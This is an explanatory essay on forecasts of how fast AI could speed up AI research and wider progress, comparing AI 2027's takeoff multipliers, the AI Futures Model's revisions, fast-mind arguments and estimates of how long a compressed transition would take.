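Forethought's simulations seldom reach ten years of AI progress in one year. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, studied the same feedback loop and got much larger figures. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They picked 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

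The speeds in the story come from a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which estimates how long it would take to get from an AI that can do all of the company's coding to superintelligence. It assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027 and that the company then stops adding computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit to relying heavily on intuition, because they think there is too little evidence to do otherwise.

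### Four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outdo the best researcher by twice as much as the best outdoes the company's median researcher | 250 |
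| Superintelligence | Outdo the best professional at every kind of thinking by twice as much as the best outdoes the median | 2,000 |

To meet the milestones, the company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run at least 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish its tasks at least 30 times faster than the best person.

The speedup, which covers only software, is the number of weeks the company would need without AI to match one week of research with it. Better software has supplied about half of past AI progress, so Kokotajlo and Lifland put the speedup of overall AI progress at about half the software figure. Their top software figure of two-thousand-fold therefore becomes a thousand-fold speedup of AI progress.

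### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next, so most of the gain has to come from using the same chips better. For example, a company that splits its chips among five teams would gain little today by giving all the chips to one team, because they would be underused while that team wrote code. If writing code took almost no time, that team could go nearly five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each such change would help.

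| Change | Guessed effect on the pace |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Losing fewer experiments to bugs and idle chips | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical coders share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, the guesses give about 5.8, and they settled on five.

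When they drew up a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a 417-fold speedup. They set this figure aside because it felt too high, which also casts some doubt on the five-fold estimate, since they reached that the same way.

They then broke the estimate into smaller steps. If every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of their computing power would cut their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. (Their formula actually gives 26%, but the error makes little difference to the result.) Thirty times 22% is about seven. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers,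 by 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best, and by roughly a half because copies of one AI lack variety, which gave 26.

Another estimate started from a survey of five AI company employees, which Forethought also used. The employees' answers implied that a workforce of this size and speed would make software progress about ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland again multiplied by 2.5 and got 24.

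Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so well, and chose 25. The results agree partly because both include a factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends' median answer was that a company staffed only by people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by people of median ability, and Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root. Without that factor, both methods give about ten, close to Forethought's median of eight.

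The next multiplier also came from the eight friends, who thought that about 3.25-fold of the difference came from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By definition the superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best person, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, rounded the result to ten and multiplied it by 25 to get 250. For superintelligence they estimated another 1.25 jumps of that ten-fold size, or about 18-fold. They cut this to eight-fold to allow for diminishing returns, and multiplying 250 by eight gives 2,000.

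The rise from 25 to 2,000 therefore assumes that the gains from a good researcher to an excellent one continue far beyond the best human researchers. AI 2027 supports this assumption with the eight answers, conversations with researchers, and the very high salaries that AI companies pay their best staff.

### From years of human work to dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland next estimated how long human researchers would take to cross each gap without AI help, if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise they expected about four years of human work, because the AI might need new training exercises, more efficient methods or a new scientific idea.

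For the next gap, AI 2027 assumes that people had put in about ten years of research by the time AI matched the median researcher, and needed five more for it to match the best. That raises the total by half, from 10 years to 15. Two more steps of the same proportion raise it to 22.5 and then 33.75, so going from the best researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher takes almost 19 more years of human work. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the total would double at each step, and the next two steps would take 60 years.

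In the simulation, the speedup grows by a constant proportion as the work gets done. It rises from 25-fold to 250-fold between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, which shortens the 19 years as follows.

| Part of the 19 years' work | Speedup from start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25 to 44 | 53 days |
| Second quarter | 44 to 79 | 30 days |
| Third quarter | 79 to 141 | 17 days |
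| Last quarter | 141 to 250 | 9 days |

The whole gap takes about 109 days (0.3 years), an average speedup of 64, and the median in AI 2027's simulation is also 0.3 years. With the other gaps added, AI 2027 gives these dates.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
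| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The intervals are wide because the estimates of human work are uncertain. For the last gap, the median estimate is 95 years, with an interval from 2.4 years to a million. The intervals should be even wider, since Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have time to vary the multipliers. Three professional forecasters they consulted at FutureSearch thought the middle gap needed less human work but expected it to take a year instead of 0.3 years. Their medians of 11.5 years of work and one year of calendar time imply a speedup of about 12 instead of 64.

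The speedup over the old pace is also smaller than these multipliers, which compare AI with people working on the same problems, because the problems get harder along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of total research effort brings the same proportional gain, which allows a rough conversion. On their median figures, people have done about 11 years of research when the superhuman coder arrives, so one more year adds about 9% to the total. By the time superintelligence arrives, the total is about 129 years, nearly 12 times as much. At 9% a year, that growth would take about 28 years. The median path thus covers 28 years of software progress at the old pace in 13 months, a speedup of about 26-fold, although the gaps add up to 118 years of human work.

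### A million-fold or a hundred-fold

In the scenario, the multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence and reaches about a million by 2035. Forethought's researchers put the limit at about a hundred times the recent pace.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into the million-fold estimate because the story would go much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000, though they think it would go well beyond that. Human research skill shows no sign of levelling off near the top, so a thousand or a million Earths would probably contain someone about ten times better at choosing experiments than anyone alive. AI designers could also try kinds of mind that evolution never produced. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, then tries to guess how deep it is miles from shore.

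The two figures use different baselines. Forethought's researchers compare future progress with the recent pace, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI with unaided people, who might never make some of the discoveries. The multiplier for those discoveries is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading the million as a loose average of a thousand-fold in some areas and infinity in others.

A million-fold multiplier over unaided people need not make progress a million times as fast as before. That would be absurd, since software that used to double in efficiency every three months would double every eight seconds. After a year with that multiplier, AI would have done a million years of human research, and a second year would only double the total. Doubling the total used to take about eight years, so progress in the second year would be only about eight times as fast.

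The forecasts conflict more directly in 2028. When superintelligence arrives in the median path, a year of human work adds less than 1% to the total instead of 9%, so the 2,000-fold multiplier equals about 170 times the old pace for software, or about 85 times for AI as a whole. This is close to Forethought's theoretical limit, and AI reaches that pace in 13 months. Davidson and Houlden's central run peaks at only about five times the old pace.

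### Objections and answers

Some critics argue from Amdahl's law that the tasks AI can't speed up would keep progress well below these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with better judgement would need fewer experiments. If it learned four times as much from each one, progress could be four times as fast even if each experiment took just as long. This is a good answer to a strict reading of the law, but the question then becomes how much judgement can improve. They believe that choosing experiments better could by itself eventually speed up progress at least a thousand-fold, but no one can yet measure judgement that far above the best people's.

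Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with Forethought about r, the returns to software research. Davidson's central estimate is 1.2, whereas they infer a value of about four from their milestones. Davidson doubles r to allow for new abilities, but they think this is too little, because old methods might never match a new result, however much computing power they use. They point out that Magnus Carlsen would not play as well as the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. The example shows that the adjustment could be large, but not how large it is for AI research.

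Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI doubted that r would stay above one for long once researchers needed more experiments and data. They expected software alone to improve efficiency less than ten-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had allowed for those limits and still expected r to stay well above one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measures such as benchmark scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in the scenario's first year, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more critical, estimating that the scenario overstated by more than 100-fold the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, though he credits its creators with warning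 of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the group's earlier forecasts with a single model. The new model calculates the speedup from coding labour, research taste and computing power for experiments, rather than assigning a speedup to each milestone in advance. It also allows computing power to grow.

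In the model, AI first takes over coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best people do, and then improves itself. Extra coding helps less and less, because experiments have to wait for chips. After that, a fast takeoff usually depends on whether AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the speedup takes less time than the last, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity".

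With Eli Lifland's median values, ideas get harder at a rate of 0.315 and taste improves at a rate of 0.248. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before, so better taste alone would not sustain the acceleration. In the old takeoff model, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group based on how fast AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on other tasks. The doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations were at least as aggressive as the old model.

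The group also reported mistakes in its earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The forecast assumed that software research never got harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. Correcting these mistakes, along with other changes, made the model's date for the milestone three to five years later. The mistakes did not affect the multipliers from 5 to 2,000.

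In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticised the new model for depending too much on METR's own measure of task length. Changing one assumption, about whether longer tasks become easier for AI to master, moved the model's predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The group accepted that the measure had serious weaknesses. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest of these, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would mean a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts full automation in May 2028. The three approaches gave similar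 dates. The group also changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had been too slow. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) This put the speedup from AI about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

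In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After the revision, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median estimate moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The group used several methods to reach its view.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
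|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date but keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model's makers were surprised because its structure is wrong, those runs have the same flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had kept.

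METR's report was the group's most important source, and METR thinks the speedup could be as low as 1.3, a figure that still includes causes other than AI. Two of the methods don't use that figure, but they rely on Anthropic's rating of its own automation and on staff reports, which may be too optimistic. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has become less comfortable with his earlier support for METR's findings and suspects that growth in computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration.

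The new evidence bears mainly on the lowest multiplier, the superhuman coder's five-fold speedup. By Cotra's method, with software supplying half of AI progress, a 1.7-fold overall speedup means that software improves about 2.4 times as fast. That is a little over halfway to five-fold on a logarithmic scale, which gives the figure some support because people still direct the research. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 apply when AI judges experiments better than any person, which Anthropic's results can't test.

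The 25-fold figure doesn't apply to the new forecast either. The group's earlier 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher required it to be 30 times as fast as the best people and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. Since December 2025, the group has only required AI to match a team of the best researchers, so the milestone could arrive in 2027 with a much smaller speedup.

The December version of the model gives an indirect reason to take the higher multipliers more seriously. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a faster self-improvement loop than the old AI 2027 model, about twice the share among all simulations. But this is partly because the group had built in a link between fast progress in coding and fast progress in research taste. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to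 take much longer usually think the delay will come after AI research is automated, when AI has to learn about fields where data is harder to collect.

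## Minds that think a thousand times faster

The AI Futures Project's forecasts include AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people. An older argument for a thousand-fold speedup starts from how slow neurons are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that neurons fire 2 to 200 times a second and pass on signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. They also give off about a million times as much heat per operation as the laws of physics require. He concludes that a mind could in principle think a million times faster than a person, getting through a year of thought in 31 seconds.

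The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a software copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

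These figures describe what physics allows. A transistor switches billions of times a second, but a chip uses the same circuits for many connections in turn, so a model running on it thinks far more slowly than the transistors switch. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that hardware with a separate circuit for each connection might run one to two million times faster than the brain. But by the same estimate, a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

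Yudkowsky also describes how fast minds might make themselves faster. Suppose engineers take 18 months to double the speed of computer chips, and the engineers are themselves software running on those chips. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after takes four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not take this result literally. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he assumes that robots speed up along with the engineers, and says that if sensors and robot hands are the limit, their speed sets the pace of progress.

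### Hanson's economy of copied brains

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out in detail how a society of fast minds might live. In his scenario, companies scan human brains, run them as software called "ems", and make as many copies of the best workers as they can pay for. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the world economy to double every few weeks.

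The economy now doubles about every 15 years. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 180 times as fast as today, which is much less than the thousand-fold gain in thinking speed. An em running at the typical speed would experience a month as 83 years, so the economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

Hanson bases his growth estimate on history. He told the Motley Fool's podcast *Rule Breaker Investing* that when people moved from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, the economy suddenly began to double at least 50 times faster. A few transitions are weak evidence for the size of the next one, and they concern the growth of the whole economy, not of intellectual progress alone.

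Hanson is also sceptical of the largest claims for fast minds. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he responds to people who imagine a million excellent ems, each running a million times as fast as a person, taking over a field of a thousand ordinary researchers. They calculate that progress would be a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries' work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the million fast ems would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

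### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power to estimate how much AI research would benefit from faster thinking.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
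| Their quality | All like the median at a leading AI company | A typical mix after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing power in total | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three of that speedup.

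Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much, since the change in labour is similar or larger. They expect AutomatedCorp to improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and most likely about 20 times as fast. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress, AI progress overall would be about ten times as fast.

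The inference works only if extra labour helps as much as missing labour hurts, which is not true in many kinds of production. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times the water would add little. The table applies the standard formula to this inference, assuming that labour and computing power matter equally at NormalCorp. After the parallel penalties that Greenblatt and Lifland use, SlowCorp has about 1/154 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times NormalCorp's labour, ignoring staff quality.

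| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by | AutomatedCorp with staff 1,000 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 13-fold | 57-fold |
| 0.8 | 26-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.67 | 45-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 78-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The speedup matches the slowdown only in the top row. In the lower rows, AutomatedCorp gains less as SlowCorp does worse. Someone who feels sure that SlowCorp would be hopeless may believe that researchers and computing power are poor substitutes, and that belief implies a small speedup. Even in the top row, minds a thousand times faster than people speed up research only 57-fold.

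Greenblatt and Lifland have a good reply to the wheat example. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and do the same exercise, with human companies in place of AutomatedCorp. The aliens might also suspect that extra labour would add little beyond their own level, but they would be wrong. There is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at the human level.

The usual answer is that companies chose their present mix of staff and chips by spending on each until another dollar brought the same return on either. Greenblatt and Lifland say that companies can't buy staff who think faster at any price. They also say that researchers now use more than ten million times as much computing power as in 2012, and neither people nor chips have become useless. But a commenter under the post objects that the limit may be experiments near the size of the largest models, the bottleneck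 that Whitfill and Wu studied.

Another commenter points out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has developed methods for working that way. A company that had always had this ratio would have automated much of its testing, so SlowCorp fails partly because the change is sudden. The commenter thinks AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt, but says people can't guess how well a properly adapted SlowCorp would do.

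The comparison also leaves out the time spent waiting for training runs to finish. In 50 years AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. Its real counterpart has one calendar year, so it would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to assume that this is possible. One commenter doubts that ten times as many chips can make a training run ten times shorter, because moving data between the chips takes up a growing share of the time.

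### How fast today's models think

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. In 2025 and 2026 leading AI models typically wrote 50 to 100 tokens a second, which is 15 to 30 times as fast. Models can run much faster on specialized chips. In 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on chips made by Cerebras. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model for Cerebras chips, and gave its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second, or about 300 times as fast as speech.

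But these ratios overstate how fast the models think. A model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a step that a specialist sees at once, and nobody has measured a person's thoughts in tokens. The fastest models are also not the most capable, so a company that wants the best judgement has to accept a slower one.

The same chips can run a few fast AI researchers or many slow ones. Yudkowsky argues that speed is more useful than numbers, because a fast processor can always do the work of several slow ones in turn, but the reverse is not always true. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, makes the same point with the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. The guide acknowledges that a group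 may do better when its members know different things.

In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, ten H100s can run either one AI researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 researchers at human speed. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast researchers therefore use as much computing power as ten million at human speed. Under the penalty Greenblatt and Lifland assume for working in parallel, the ten million would do about ten times as much useful work as NormalCorp's staff, and the 200,000 fast ones would do 162 times as much.

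In February 2026 Anthropic began to offer a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. The price is higher partly because a chip does the most work when it serves many requests together, which slows each request. For the same money, a company could run six ordinary copies. With a parallel penalty exponent of 0.5, six copies do about 2.4 times as much as one, so the fast mode only just breaks even. With an exponent of 0.75, which is a milder penalty, they do 3.8 times as much and are the better buy.

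An AI agent also spends time waiting for programs to run, tests to finish and web pages to load. If tools take up half of its time, an agent that thought instantly would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI ran into this problem when it built Codex-Spark, and had to cut the delay in each exchange between a user's computer and its servers by 80%. Agents can shorten some waits by writing faster tests or running several at once. While an agent waits, its chips can run other agents, so waiting wastes time more than computing power.

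### A one-hour experiment that lasts six weeks

A mind a thousand times faster than a person's would find everything outside it a thousand times slower.

| Event | How long it takes | How long that is for a mind 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A quick test of a program | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| A bacterium dividing, at best | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| A short experiment | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
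| A human cell dividing | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Training a leading AI model | 3 months | 250 years |
| A large drug trial | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |

The bottleneck rule implies that a researcher who spends half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments could at most double their pace, however fast they thought. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, attributes this objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thought.

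*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares a fast AI with a room from a Japanese cartoon, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. The room would do little for science, since its occupants would soon run out of things they could learn by thought alone. The essay argues that most of the room's drawbacks don't apply to a fast AI or could be reduced. For instance, an AI could stay in touch with a laboratory and direct thousands of experiments while it thought.

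The AI could also use its six weeks to choose a better experiment. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much thought can get out of a little data. On an Earth where the average person is far cleverer than now, a picture from another universe arrives every ten years as a pattern of flickering stars. Physicists study each one until the next arrives, and after the first few they know much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see.

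Even in this story, the physicists need new data. After ten years of work on the first picture, they have two rival theories. The second picture rules one out almost at once, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

Yudkowsky also gives a rule that limits such gains. One bit of new data, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. With a trillion possible explanations, a perfect researcher needs about 40 yes-or-no experiments. A researcher whose experiments each eliminate a quarter of the possibilities needs 96, so the perfect researcher would be only 2.4 times faster. For a hundred-fold gain, people's experiments would have to eliminate less than 1% each. That may be true in some fields, and many experiments return far more than one bit, but the gain still depends on how poorly people choose experiments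 now.

Smaller experiments help only if their results carry over to full-size models. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, better algorithms will let it train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on a hundred chips. That would allow a huge number of tests, although a week would still feel like 19 years to a mind a thousand times as fast as a person's. One commenter doubts that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn to reason. Another suggestion in the discussion is to settle for a smaller final model. Training it with a thousandth of the computation would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms, but that might be worth it if research at that scale ran a hundred times faster.

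### Better thinking

Yudkowsky expects improvements in the design of minds to matter more than their speed or numbers. He argues in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that a chimpanzee cannot do in 100 years what a person does in 95.

The blog post *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains how the gains from better thinking might multiply. A weak programmer may plan twice as many steps as a project needs and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. In a large project, planners divide the work at many levels. If a better mind saved half the effort at each of ten levels, it would finish about a thousand times sooner. But this calculation assumes that people waste half their effort at every level and that no step is an experiment with a fixed length.

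The post leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as a person at AI research. Three is more likely if progress comes from a long series of small successes, each of which has to be complete before anyone can see the next, and a thousand is more likely if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have.

Darwin's theory of evolution is one such breakthrough, since people could see the results of natural selection everywhere long before he explained them. The post also reports that, according to some physicists, general relativity might have come much later without Einstein, because no observation at the time required it. A faster or better mind could have found either theory years earlier without a new experiment. But according to the post, a million copies of Einstein working on one project would probably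 spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

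## How long the transition would last at each speed

At twice the old pace, the speed METR found for AI research at Anthropic, progress that used to take a century takes 50 years. At ten times the old pace it takes ten years, at a hundred times one year, and at a thousand times about five weeks. A century of future change is hard to picture, so MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a past century.

### The twentieth century, compressed

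*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925. In that scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The ten-fold column below follows this timeline, and the last two columns fit the same events into even less time.

| Event | Real length | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
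|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific flight to Moon landing | 38 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| Manhattan Project, from its start to Hiroshima | 3 years | 3 to 4 months | 11 days | 26 hours |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| Kennedy's decision on Khrushchev's ultimatum | about 3 hours | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |

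Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At ten-fold speed, they would have had 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people would not. If people sped up equally, nobody would notice. To picture the ten-fold case, they suggest imagining the real century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The equivalent would be ten minutes a day at a hundred-fold and one minute at a thousand-fold. Elections and budgets would also keep their schedules, so an American president's four-year term would cover 40 years of technological change at ten-fold and 400 at a hundred-fold. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared the hundred-fold case to a medieval king having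 a decade to get from bows and arrows to atomic weapons.

### When the speedup keeps growing

If AI improves the AI that does the research, the pace of progress is more likely to climb than to jump once to a fixed multiple, such as ten-fold, and stay there. The length of the transition then depends on how quickly the pace climbs and where it levels off.

| Speedup | Time for a century of progress | Speedup at the end |
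|---|---|---|
| Constant 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every year, stops at 10 | 11.2 years | 10 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every year | 5.2 years | 71 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every three months | 1.8 years | 280 |
| Constant 100 | 1 year | 100 |

If S is the starting speedup and T the time it takes to double, the progress made after t years is S × T × (2^(t/T) − 1) / ln 2. Setting this to 100 and solving for t gives the third and fourth rows.

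Most of the change on these paths comes at the end. When the speedup doubles every year, the first half of the 5.2 years brings only 14 years of progress, and the last twelve months bring about 50. Halfway through, the world would be changing fast but still be familiar, and the other 86 years of progress would come in the second half.

The doubling time matters much less if the speedup has a low ceiling. If progress can never run more than ten times faster, the century of progress takes 11.2 years when the speedup doubles every year and 10.3 years when it doubles every three months. So people who expect slow experiments to impose a low ceiling have little reason to care how quickly AI reaches it.

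All these paths also start from a two-fold speedup of science and technology as a whole, which nobody has observed. METR's doubling covers only one company's progress on AI.

### Factories, power and robots

The transition lasts until people can use the main advances, so it includes the time it takes to build them. If companies need five years to build the factories after AI has worked out a century's worth of technology, the transition takes 15 years at ten-fold, six at a hundred-fold and 5.1 at a thousand-fold. Companies would start building before AI finished the research, which would shorten the ten-fold transition most. Even without this overlap, going from a hundred-fold to a thousand-fold saves only about eleven months.

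According to Forethought, training a leading AI model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Its researchers expect AI to take over the work in that order. They put the odds that progress would then accelerate at roughly 50% if AI improves only software, 75% if it also designs chips, and 90% if robots build the chip factories as well. These odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

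The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to sustain itself. Doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which new ones are built, whereas doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of new ideas. In one of Forethought's scenarios, improving software and chip design is not enough, and AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace because it has to wait for construction. It later becomes extremely fast, doubling in months or less.

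MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion of this kind to follow the intellectual one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, estimate its speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI directing human workers could raise physical output ten-fold within a few years, that robot factories built with current technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. By comparison, the world economy now takes about 20 years to double.

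If robots could do a thousandth of the world's physical work at the start, their capacity would have to double ten times to match what people do now. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or just under four years if the first doubling took a year and each later one took a quarter less time than the one before. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, before it ran short of energy captured on Earth.

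In the growth model behind Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), unlimited thinking raises the world's output only about four-fold if machines, buildings and technology are held fixed. Output grows further only as technology improves or people build more equipment, and both take time.

### Permission and decisions

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that regulated activities would lag most. For instance, testing and approving a new drug would still take about nine years unless trials got shorter, however much other work sped up.

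MacAskill expects private companies to hand their management to AI fairly quickly and governments to do so much more slowly, because of privacy, procurement rules and doubts about whether a machine may legitimately hold power. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this was unlikely to make Congress nearly fast enough, and agreed that it would probably take too long even to adopt the idea.

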